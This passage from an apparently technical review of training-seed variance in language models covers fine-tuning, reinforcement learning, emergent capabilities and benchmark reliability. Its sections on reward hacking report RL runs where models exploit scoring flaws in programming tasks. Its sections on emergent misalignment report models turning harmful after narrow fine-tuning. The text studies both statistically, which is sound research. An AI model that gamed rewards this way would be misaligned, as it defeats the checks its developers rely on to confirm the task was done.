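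The scores match because those 240 questions split evenly. In the crossed model of the previous section, these differences belong to the run-by-item term wᵢⱼ, which averages out over many items, whereas a general difference uⱼ between runs does not. If no run is better in general, and a run's luck on one item is independent of its luck on others, the standard deviation of run scores is

√(d / 2N)

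where N is the number of items and d is the share of them on which two runs differ in correctness. With d at 0.24 and 1,000 items, this gives 1.1 points. With 10,000 items of the same kind it gives 0.35 points, even though the runs disagree just as often. A small spread in scores may therefore mean only that the test was long.

### Starting weights or data order

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) averaged the predictions of several models that differed only in their seeds. This method, called ensembling, helps only when the models make different errors. Each model had 300 million parameters and was trained on 200 million tokens. The researchers estimated that a very large ensemble would reach a loss (average prediction error) of 3.34, while a single model, however large, would reach only 3.43. An ensemble of three models already had a loss below 3.43.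 Changing the seeds moved their estimates of such limits by at most 0.02.

Their ensembles varied both the starting weights and the data order, but they found that varying either one alone gave most of the benefit. The two contributions must therefore overlap, because two separate contributions of more than half each would add up to more than the whole. (This benefit measures how differently the members predict, which is not the same as the variance of their scores.)

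A plausible reason is that training amplifies small differences. Once two runs have diverged because they started from different weights, also giving them different data orders may change little. An analyst who measures the variance from each source separately then cannot add the two to get the total. Separating the sources properly would take a crossed design and an interaction term.

### Do larger models converge?

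Two runs can choose the same answer with very different confidence, which kappa ignores. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore compared the runs' full probability distributions for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s))

The sum is over all possible next tokens s, and it is zero only when the distributions p and q are identical. If one run gives a token a probability of 90%, another gives it 60%, and both put the rest on the same other token, the runs favor the same token but have a divergence of 0.23 nats.

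They applied this measure to five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at every size, using 4,662 tokens of held-out text. For about the first 16 steps, the models still gave every token about the same probability. They then rapidly became more alike until step 256, as they all learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when they began to use context, they diverged sharply. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The average prediction error fell throughout, even while the runs were growing less alike.

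Agreement between runs also depended on the word. It rose for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of", but for rare words it ended lower than it started.

The trend with size is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on a single run of a large model, but it comes from models of at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The five seeds also include one of the two outlier runs at the largest size, which may make runs at that size look less convergent than they usually are. Agreement on benchmark answers did not recover in the same way, since kappa stayed near 0.5. Ten models with 7 billion parameters, trained from different seeds, exist, but van der Wal and colleagues note that the models' intermediate checkpoints are not public.

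### Fine-tuning

Most developers fine-tune one finished model and never repeat pre-training, so the variation they see comes only from fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) reports results from fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. It measures the spread in accuracy and how often pairs of runs gave the same answer.

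Their opening illustration shows two runs with 60% accuracy that agree on only 20% of items. That is the lowest agreement possible, because two runs that are each right on 60% of items must both be right on at least 20%. Measured agreement was usually far higher, for example 98% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, they report an average accuracy of 90% but say that both runs in a pair were right on only 52% of items. These figures cannot both be correct, because at 90% accuracy the overlap would have to be about 80% or more.

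The table below uses their other results as a check. It covers six tasks with two possible answers, so when two runs disagree, one is right and the other is wrong. The last column gives √(d / 2N), where d is the observed disagreement and N is the size of the task's public validation set.

| Task | Items | Pairs of runs disagree on | Observed SD of accuracy (points) | SD expected from item-level luck alone (points) |
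|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 40,430 | 4.0% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5,463 | 3.2% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 3,270 | 5.2% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| WiC (word meaning in context) | 638 | 20.9% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 32.4% | 12.8 | 4.0 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 4,848 | 23.8% | 12.2 | 0.5 |

Luck on individual test items accounts for essentially all of the spread on the first three tasks, so there is no sign that any run was better in general. It accounts for almost none of the spread on MultiRC, where some runs must have been far worse than others. Training set size doesn't explain this well, since MultiRC has a fairly large training set and Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.25 between training set size and spread.

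In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion parameters, to reason in Greek. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For weeks they compared data sets and recipes using single runs. Then they retrained one configuration with three seeds, which changed the matrices' starting values and the data order, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation was 4.4 points and the range 7.7, larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

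The range of three runs is only a rough baseline for judging the size of other effects, and these scores look more like one bad run than general scatter. That run scored 35.6 on logic, while the other two scored 56.2 and 54.0. In 41% of its answers, it also omitted the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

The scoring may have magnified a narrow fault. Logic is one of three subjects in the overall average, and its score gives equal weight to three kinds of item, those whose correct answer is "true", "false" or "unknown". In one configuration the researchers mention, a new seed cut accuracy on the "true" items from 84.7% to 17.3% because the model answered "unknown" more often. With the three subjects also weighted equally, a drop of 67 points on one kind of item lowers the overall average by 67 / 9, or about 7.5 points, nearly the whole gap between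 the runs.

Whatever its cause, the spread made their single-run comparisons unreliable. They calculate that detecting their 6.3-point effect with 90% power would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Even these run counts are uncertain, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. One accuracy effect remained credible despite the spread, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training, which they estimated across 15 separately trained models. Some behavior barely depended on the seed. All three runs reasoned almost entirely in Greek, in traces of 132, 148 and 152 words.

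### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Correctness vs Efficiency* to train models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on programming-contest problems. Depending on the reward, a program had to pass either all the tests or only those with inputs below a certain size. To check their results against training noise, the researchers ran three seeds for each of three such rewards at both model sizes, eighteen runs in all.

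The scores were far steadier than in the Greek study. At 32 billion parameters the standard deviation between seeds was about half a point or less, with averages of 61.7% under the loosest of the three rewards and 61.6% under the strictest. At 7 billion it was 0.7 to 1.0 points. (A caption assigns these scores to the benchmark's hard problems, but the failure rates there leave at most about 45% solved, so they presumably cover the whole benchmark.)

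One of the three fine-tuning runs went badly and none of the eighteen reinforcement learning runs did, but this contrast could easily come from something other than the training stage. The studies also differ in model, task and scoring. Zheng and colleagues averaged ten attempts per problem, while Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a single greedy answer. The shared starting model can't explain the contrast, because the Greek fine-tuning runs shared one too.

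How the models failed varied more between seeds than how often they succeeded. On hard problems, the larger models trained with the strictest reward gave wrong or crashing programs 49.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between seeds, and exceeded the time or memory limit 8.7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Some of this variation is rollout noise. With ten attempts at each of the 123 hard problems, chance in the attempts alone could produce standard deviations of up to about 1.4 and 0.8 points, so only the variation in wrong or crashing programs is clearly larger than chance could produce. The choice of reward still mattered more than the seed, since the loosest of the three rewards doubled the share of programs that exceeded the limits, to 17.3%.

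### Is the variation harmless?

In 2023 Keller Jordan argued that variation between runs is largely harmless. He said that on data like the training data, repeated runs have nearly the same underlying accuracy, and their test scores differ mostly because a test set is finite. This is compatible with an earlier warning from Alexander D'Amour and colleagues that runs which do equally well on ordinary test data can diverge on data unlike their training data.

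The newer results mostly support Jordan when training goes normally. The spread on QQP, QNLI and BoolQ fits his view, and 48 of the 50 PolyPythias runs showed no sign of trouble. His view does not hold when training goes wrong, as it did in the two runs with loss spikes and probably in some of the MultiRC runs. Those runs also do worse on ordinary benchmarks, and a developer who trains only once has no other run to compare with.

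There is less evidence for D'Amour's view, since none of these studies set out to test repeated runs on deliberately unfamiliar data. The closest evidence comes from Fehlauer and colleagues, who found that runs diverge on rare words while improving overall. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias. These differences resemble what D'Amour warned of, but Van der Wal and colleagues attribute them to small and poorly made tests. Without repeated measurements of each model, it is hard to say whether they are right.

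Jordan's "harmless" also refers to averages. Zhou and colleagues point to medical diagnosis, where the answer for the individual patient matters. Even on QQP, where the five runs had almost the same accuracy, two of them gave different answers to about one question in 25.

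## Runs that split into success and failure, and behaviour that appears at different times

The benchmarks in the previous section resembled the models' training data. But when a test depends on a general rule that a model might not learn in training, repeated runs can split into two groups, depending on whether the model learned the rule. A bell-shaped random effect describes such runs badly because it assumes that most lie near the average.

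In an invented example, 70% of a recipe's runs learn a skill and score around 90%, while the rest score around 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 points within each group. The overall mean is 66% and the overall standard deviation is about 37 points. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation puts 48% of runs between 30% and 80%, although fewer than one run in 200 falls in that range. It also puts 18% of runs above 100%. A logistic model fits better, because a large τ pushes success rates toward both ends of the scale. But with a typical rate of 50% and a τ of 3, it still puts 36% of runs between 20% and 80%.

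### Two rules that fit the same training data

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?", and a model can do this by following either of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main auxiliary verb. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main auxiliary gives correct English. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The models also had to copy other sentences, some of which had a structure that favours the correct rule.

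The researchers trained 80 runs for each combination of model depth and training mix, then tested them on sentences where the two rules give different answers. When 90% of the copied sentences favored the correct rule, most six-layer runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer runs clustered around 70%, which the researchers attribute to a lack of capacity to learn either rule properly. Even when all the copied sentences favored the correct rule, some runs learned the wrong one.

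Models following either rule score nearly 100% on ordinary test questions, so a developer who used only those questions could not tell the two kinds of model apart. D'Amour and colleagues warned about this problem.

### The mixture model

A mixture model gives each group of runs its own distribution:

f(y) = π f₁(y) + (1 − π) f₀(y)

Here π is the probability that a run succeeds, f₁ is the distribution of scores among successful runs, and f₀ is the distribution among failed ones. If the two groups have means μ₁ and μ₀ and variances σ₁² and σ₀², then across all runs

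mean = πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀

variance = πσ₁² + (1 − π)σ₀² + π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

In the invented example, the variance is 16 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 80² = 1,360 squared points, and all but 16 of those come from the gap between the groups. Raising π from 70% to 75% would add 4 points to the overall mean, and so would raising the successful runs' average from 90% to about 96%. A developer worried about getting a failed model would want the first improvement, but couldn't tell from the overall mean which of the two had happened.

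When the groups are far apart, a cutoff is enough to sort the runs. Zhao and colleagues set it at 20% accuracy in one experiment and 50% in another. If the groups overlap, an analyst has to estimate π and both distributions together, which takes many more runs.

### A smooth chance behind a sudden jump

Some skills seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Some researchers think larger models gain a new capacity at that point, while others attribute the jump to all-or-nothing scoring that hides gradual progress. Zhao and colleagues suggest a third explanation: the chance that a training run succeeds rises smoothly with size, but a curve drawn from one run at each size jumps.

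The table shows how this could happen if successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 10%. The numbers are invented.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average of many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 45% | 46% | 10% |
| 4 | 65% | 62% | 90% |
| 5 | 85% | 78% | 90% |

The average score rises steadily with model size, but the most common score jumps by 80 points between sizes 3 and 4. A developer who trains one model per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from 10% to 90%, and a 43% chance of seeing the score fall at least once. Using the same seed at every size doesn't prevent this, because a seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

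To test the idea, the researchers trained small models on addition and counting, then gave them longer problems than any in training. They used 200 seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, but the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs.

The distribution itself changed abruptly at one point, when highly successful runs first appeared. This happened at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead of depth. Most runs still failed at that size, so someone who trained only one model per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size needed for success.

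On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the models became wider, although accuracy among the successful runs kept improving. The average fell because runs became less likely to succeed, which a plot of the average alone would not have shown.

The scoring method does not explain the two groups either. The main measure counted an answer as correct only if every token was right, but the runs still formed two clusters under a continuous measure, the largest prediction error on any token in the answer, averaged over problems.

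### Language models with a new top layer

Because training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then further trained 80 copies, each with different random weights, on each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

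When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one cluster that scored near 0% and another that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or more. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a copy had relearned the answer format, and is little evidence of differences in knowledge.

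The researchers checked for more than one peak with Hartigan's dip test, which finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. A gap larger than chance would plausibly produce is evidence against a single peak. At the 10% mixture, the test rejected a single peak in the models' prediction error on MMLU (p < 0.001). The same models' loss on their training data had one smooth peak, so the split was specific to the MMLU skill.

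When a test rejects a single peak, the distribution could have two peaks or more. At the 5% mixture, for example, low-scoring copies formed separate clusters in prediction error that weren't visible in accuracy.

These 80 copies are weaker evidence about full training runs than 80 full runs would be, because they shared every weight below the top layer when the extra training began and were relearning something the original model could already do. Full runs might vary more, because all their layers start out different, or less, because ordinary pre-training uses far more data. The comparison between sizes is also flawed. At the 10% mixture, all copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached about 25% or more, but the researchers trained them for five passes over the data and the smaller ones for only two.

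### When the skill arrives

Models with full, separate training runs show a similar pattern. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the fifty Pythia runs from the previous section. In one test, the model was given a sequence of numbers followed by most of the same sequence again, and had to predict the next number. The researchers counted the skill as learned if the model's most likely answer was right at the end of training, then searched the saved checkpoints for the first correct answer.

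Some runs of the smaller models never learned the skill, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned it at different times.

The chance of success therefore depends on when training stops. If t is the step at which a run acquires the skill and T is the last step, then

π(T) = P(t ≤ T)

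A run that has failed by a given training step may still succeed with more training. This probably does not apply to the failed arithmetic runs of Zhao and colleagues, because those models had already converged on their training data and had little left to learn from it.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the timing to the model's attention heads, units that work in parallel to determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. They copied attention patterns from the first checkpoint with the right answer into the checkpoint just before it. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. For the number sequence, the important heads included one that attends to the previous token and one that copies an earlier token.

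The researchers chose those heads for their effect on the same example, so the selection itself accounts for some of the recovery. An experiment on an artificial task is more convincing. Models there normally improved in sudden steps after long plateaus, but when the researchers biased attention toward the correct pattern, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Different seeds also learned the parts of that task in different orders. (For most of Pythia's training the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a skill that seems to appear instantly could have taken several hundred steps.)

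### How many runs it takes to see a failure

If each run fails with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.1, five runs all succeed 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a developer needs 29 runs, since log(0.05) / log(0.9) = 28.4.

| Chance that a run fails | Chance that five runs all succeed | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
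|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

A few successful runs with no failures do not rule out a high failure rate. By the same formula, five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, and the ten successes at each of the larger Pythia sizes with a rate of up to 26%. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of their ten largest runs went badly wrong. If they had trained only five of those ten, chosen at random, they would have had a 22% chance of missing both failures.

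Rare failures also distort the estimated standard deviation between runs. Suppose one run in ten fails, and scores are again near 90% or 10%. The true standard deviation is about 24 points. With five runs, a developer has a 59% chance of seeing no failures and estimating about 4 points, and a 33% chance of seeing one failure and estimating about 36. Two or more failures would give a higher estimate still, so five runs are unlikely to produce an estimate close to 24.

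### The onset of reward hacking

Run-to-run differences in timing also affect safety. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, using 33 recipes that differed in settings such as model size, problem order, attempts per problem and learning rate. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited a scoring flaw.

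The time of onset varied between repeats of the same recipe. The model's behaviour before training predicted it poorly, and some models that exploited the flaw more often at the start took longer to reach onset. Chance early in training can plausibly produce such differences. Training can't reinforce an exploit until one occurs, and if one rollout in 1,000 exploits the flaw, a step with 256 rollouts (about the average in these runs) has only a 23% chance of containing an exploit.

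Deng and colleagues built a simulator that works in the same way. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, exploit the flaw or do neither. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of rollouts and then adjusts the probabilities using patterns learned from real runs. An exploit on one problem can raise the probability of exploits on others. Repeating the simulation gives a distribution of onset times.

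The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict onset under eight new recipes for a model with 4 billion. Each new recipe also had ten real runs. They split these into two sets of five, used one set to predict the median onset in the other, and repeated the split 100 times. Predictions from five real runs had an average error of 23.5%, and the simulator had an error of 11.3%.

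The 23.5% directly measures run variation, because it shows how far the medians of two sets of five runs differ under the same recipe. The ranking of the eight recipes by onset was also unstable, with a rank correlation of only 0.67 between the two sets, compared with 0.85 for the simulator.

Even a perfect forecast would have some error when tested against the median of five noisy runs. The median of each set of five is roughly half as far from the ten-run median as from the other set's median, so a forecaster who knew the ten-run median would have an error of about 12%. The simulator's 11.3% error is therefore about as low as this test can measure. The simulator's advantage over the real runs nearly disappeared for early onsets, which matter most to a developer who wants a safety margin. On a penalty score for predicting the earliest fifth of onsets, the simulator got 7.9% and the real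 runs got 8.3%.

For runs that never reached onset, Deng and colleagues recorded the last training step as the onset time. This leaves a recipe's median unchanged as long as more than half of its runs reached onset, but it makes the average too early and can understate the spread. In survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, such a run would count only as evidence that onset comes after the last step, if at all. One version, the cure model, includes a probability that the event never happens, which makes it a mixture model for times.

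The effect of the training recipe was visible despite the variation between runs. The researchers used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the training problems. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average under these orderings than under four standard orderings.

### An effect that changed sign

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied whether a model's written reasoning affects its decisions. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to speak or stay silent at points in a group conversation. They either cut its reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. If the content of the reasoning matters, cutting it off halfway should change fewer decisions than replacing it with filler. Before any further training, cutting it off changed 27.7% of decisions and filler changed 40.3%, a gap of 12.6 percentage points.

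They then trained the model with three seeds, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions. The gaps were +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points. Each was statistically significant within its own run, with a p-value of 0.02 or lower, even though one had the opposite sign. The p-values accounted for the choice of conversations but not for variation between training runs.

A second reward, which added a bonus when decisions depended on the reasoning, gave gaps of +8.0, +11.0 and +6.3 points. The averages for the two rewards differ by 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 5.4 when each run is treated as one observation. With only one run of each, the result could have ranged from an 18-point advantage for the bonus to a 4.7-point advantage for the plain reward. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the rewards as indistinguishable. Three runs are also too few to tell whether the negative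 gap belongs to a separate cluster or is ordinary scatter.

### One seed per combination

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on unrelated requests that develops after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor financial advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured it in eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 data sets. They tested the resulting 104 models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of harmful behaviour. Their score is 0 for no change from the original model and 1 for the worst possible result. Each model's average score over the 13 data sets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

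Each combination of model and data set had only one training run, so the model-by-data-set interaction can't be separated from the run effect. If one model gives an unusually bad result with one data set, another seed might give a different result. Domingues and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the test items, which they acknowledge leaves out variation between seeds and so understates the total uncertainty.

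Averaging over 13 data sets makes the ranking of models somewhat less sensitive to run effects. Nobody has measured those effects here, but if they were independent with a standard deviation of 0.10, they alone would give the difference between two models' averages a standard error of about 0.04. The two most affected models are 0.26 apart, so new seeds would be very unlikely to reverse their order. The third and sixth models are only 0.04 apart, so their order could easily change.

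The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B is also unlikely to be luck, because it held across all 13 data sets. If each run had a 21% chance of producing clear misalignment, 13 runs would all miss it only 5% of the time. (This treats the data sets as equally likely to cause it.)

Claims about particular kinds of behavior are less secure. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates on a standard eight-question test, their largest difference on any one behavior had a median of 0.28 across pairs. Domingues and colleagues compare this with a noise level of 0.07, which they estimated by resampling test items for the same fine-tuned model. Retraining that model with a different seed might give a higher noise level, so some of the 0.28 could come from the seed.

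They also trained control models on harmless answers to the same prompts, with the same seed, and argue that training randomness therefore cannot explain a difference from the control. That conclusion is too strong, because a shared seed gives both models the same starting values, but the effect of those values may depend on the answers in the training data. Measuring how much it does would require training with more seeds.

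*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against a clean split into misaligned and well-behaved runs. The researchers fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules and looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss nonetheless behaved clearly better. The largest such gap in behaviour shrank as they collected more test responses, as one would expect if it was mostly measurement noise. However, they varied the schedule for only one model and one data set, so the result does not rule out a rare cluster of runs that more seeds would reveal.

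Sudden changes in behaviour can also come from the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, which then lasted through another round of harmful advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the quick, lasting recovery largely disappeared. A sharp shift in the fine-tuned weights during the first phase also did not recur in later phases.

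Repeating 20 of the 104 combinations in the benchmark of Domingues and colleagues with a second seed would be enough to estimate the standard deviation between runs to within about 16%, if run effects are bell-shaped and similar across combinations. If one run in ten behaves very differently, the 20 extra runs would have an 88% chance of including at least one such run.

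## Models, scaffolds and graders in benchmark rankings

A leaderboard ranks finished models, each usually from a single training run, so it cannot show where a second run would have placed. A model's score also depends on the tasks, the scaffold and, for open-ended answers, the grader. These effects are much easier to study because an evaluator can change the tasks, scaffold or grader without training another model. Evaluators can use generalizability theory to estimate how much such changes could alter a ranking.

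### Generalizability theory

Psychologists developed generalizability theory for exams and ratings of people. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a later textbook. Classical test theory, the older approach, combines all sources of error in a mark into one term, whereas generalizability theory gives each source its own variance component. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies this method to human and AI markers of a Chinese-language exam.

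An analyst first chooses the object of measurement, meaning what the scores should distinguish. In an exam this is the students, and on a leaderboard it could be the models or complete systems of model and scaffold. The analyst then fits a crossed multilevel model to estimate a variance component for the object, for each source of error and for their interactions. In a decision study, the analyst uses those components to predict how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of tasks, scaffolds or graders, before anyone pays for the tests.

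For ranking models on one benchmark, Hardy and colleagues use this formula:

reliability = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/nₜ + σ²(model × scaffold)/nₛ + σ²(residual)/(nₜnₛ)]

Here nₜ is the number of tasks and nₛ the number of scaffolds, and every model attempts every task with every scaffold.

| Term | Meaning | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(model) | Lasting differences between models, averaged over tasks and scaffolds | Nothing; this is the signal |
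| σ²(model × task) | Some models do unusually well or badly on particular tasks | More tasks |
| σ²(model × scaffold) | Some models suit particular scaffolds | More scaffolds |
| σ²(residual) | Luck in one attempt, plus any fit specific to one model, task and scaffold together | More tasks or more scaffolds |

The formula leaves out general task difficulty and general scaffold quality because they affect all the models alike. A change of scaffold can reorder models only if it changes some models' scores more than others'. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites an example from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold built for software tasks and 34% with a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Claude stayed 22 points ahead.

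### A worked example

Suppose the variances, in squared log-odds, are 1.0 for models, 1.0 for model-by-task, 0.8 for model-by-scaffold and 3.29 for the residual. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is

1.0 / (1.0 + 1.0/50 + 0.8/2 + 3.29/100) = 1.0 / 1.453 = 0.69

Almost all the error comes from the 0.4 for scaffolds, which more tasks cannot reduce.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Reliability |
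|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.71 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.54 |

Three of these designs use 100 attempts per model, but their reliability ranges from 0.54 to 0.79. An evaluator limited to a fixed number of attempts would therefore do better to halve the tasks and double the scaffolds, if building two more scaffolds takes little work.

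A reliability coefficient is easier to judge as a chance of getting two models in the right order. If the effects are normally distributed, the chance for two models picked at random is

1/2 + arcsin(√reliability) / π

with the angle in radians. A reliability of 0.69 gives 81%, and 0.81 gives 86%. A reliability of zero gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The chance is lower for two models that are close in ability, which are often the ones people most want to compare.

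A benchmark can rank models reliably even when their absolute scores are unreliable. If a policy applies to any model that scores above 60%, an easier set of tasks or a better scaffold can raise a model's score above that threshold without changing its rank. Measures of the reliability of absolute scores, which generalizability theory calls dependability, therefore also treat differences in overall task difficulty and scaffold quality as error. Hardy and colleagues found that dependability was lower than ranking reliability on all nine of their benchmarks and close to zero on several.

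### Models and systems on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues took their main data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton University. The data cover 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks by 54 models with 13 scaffolds, though only two or three scaffolds appear on any one benchmark. For each benchmark, Hardy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian logistic model with random effects for tasks, models, scaffolds and every pair of these. They calculated reliability with two objects of measurement, the model and the complete system.

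For complete systems, general scaffold quality and the fit between model and scaffold become signal:

reliability = [σ²(model) + σ²(scaffold) + σ²(model × scaffold)] / [the same sum + (σ²(model × task) + σ²(scaffold × task) + σ²(residual))/nₜ]

If the invented example also has variances of 0.6 for scaffolds and 1.0 for scaffold-by-task, the signal is 2.4 and the error with 50 tasks is 5.29/50, or 0.11, which gives a reliability of 0.96. More tasks reduce every part of this error, so reliability approaches 1 as tasks are added.

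| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (research programming) | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific data analysis) | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
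| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO (contest programming) | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA (practical assistance) | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web (tasks on live websites) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

By the formula for pairs, two randomly chosen models would be ranked in the right order 63% of the time at a reliability of 0.148 and 87% of the time at 0.841. Even with unlimited tasks, none of the model figures would rise by more than 0.10.

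Hardy and colleagues also calculated how well two scaffolds agree about the order of the models when both use the same tasks:

inter-scaffold reliability = [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/nₜ] / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/nₜ + σ²(model × scaffold) + σ²(residual)/nₜ]

A model's strengths on particular tasks count as signal here because both scaffolds are run on those tasks. The value is 0.54 in the invented example. On the real benchmarks, it ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard.

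These values nearly match the model reliabilities in the table, as the formulas imply if each model's score comes from one scaffold. If so, averaging each model's score over two scaffolds would raise GAIA's ceiling from 0.33 to 0.49, far more than adding any number of tasks could.

Some of the individual figures are weak. USACO has 13 models and 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran with both scaffolds. These data can barely separate a good model from a good match between model and scaffold, so the estimate of 0.375 must depend heavily on the prior. SciCode's high reliability also calls for caution, because every model solved less than 10% of its tasks, and at such low scores one more solved task changes the log-odds a lot.

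The τ-bench data include the benchmark's few-shot scaffold, which shows the model worked examples. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* notes a report that the examples for the airline tasks overlap with the test.

### How much scaffolds matter elsewhere

Scaffolds made much less difference in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three open-weight models through three scaffolds on the same 642 software engineering tasks. Tasks accounted for 32% of the variance in success, models for 2.7% and scaffolds for 0.3%. Scaffolds had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

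A model share of 2.7% can still support a ranking because it describes a single attempt. Task difficulty cancels when all the models face the same tasks, and averaging over 642 tasks shrinks most of the remaining 65% to about 0.1%. The fit between model and scaffold could still change the ranking. There was some sign of this, since one of the models, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two.

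The choice of scaffolds probably explains much of the contrast with the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three general coding scaffolds, while the leaderboard mostly compares a general-purpose scaffold with one tailored to the benchmark. An estimate of the variance between scaffolds applies only to the kind of scaffolds studied.

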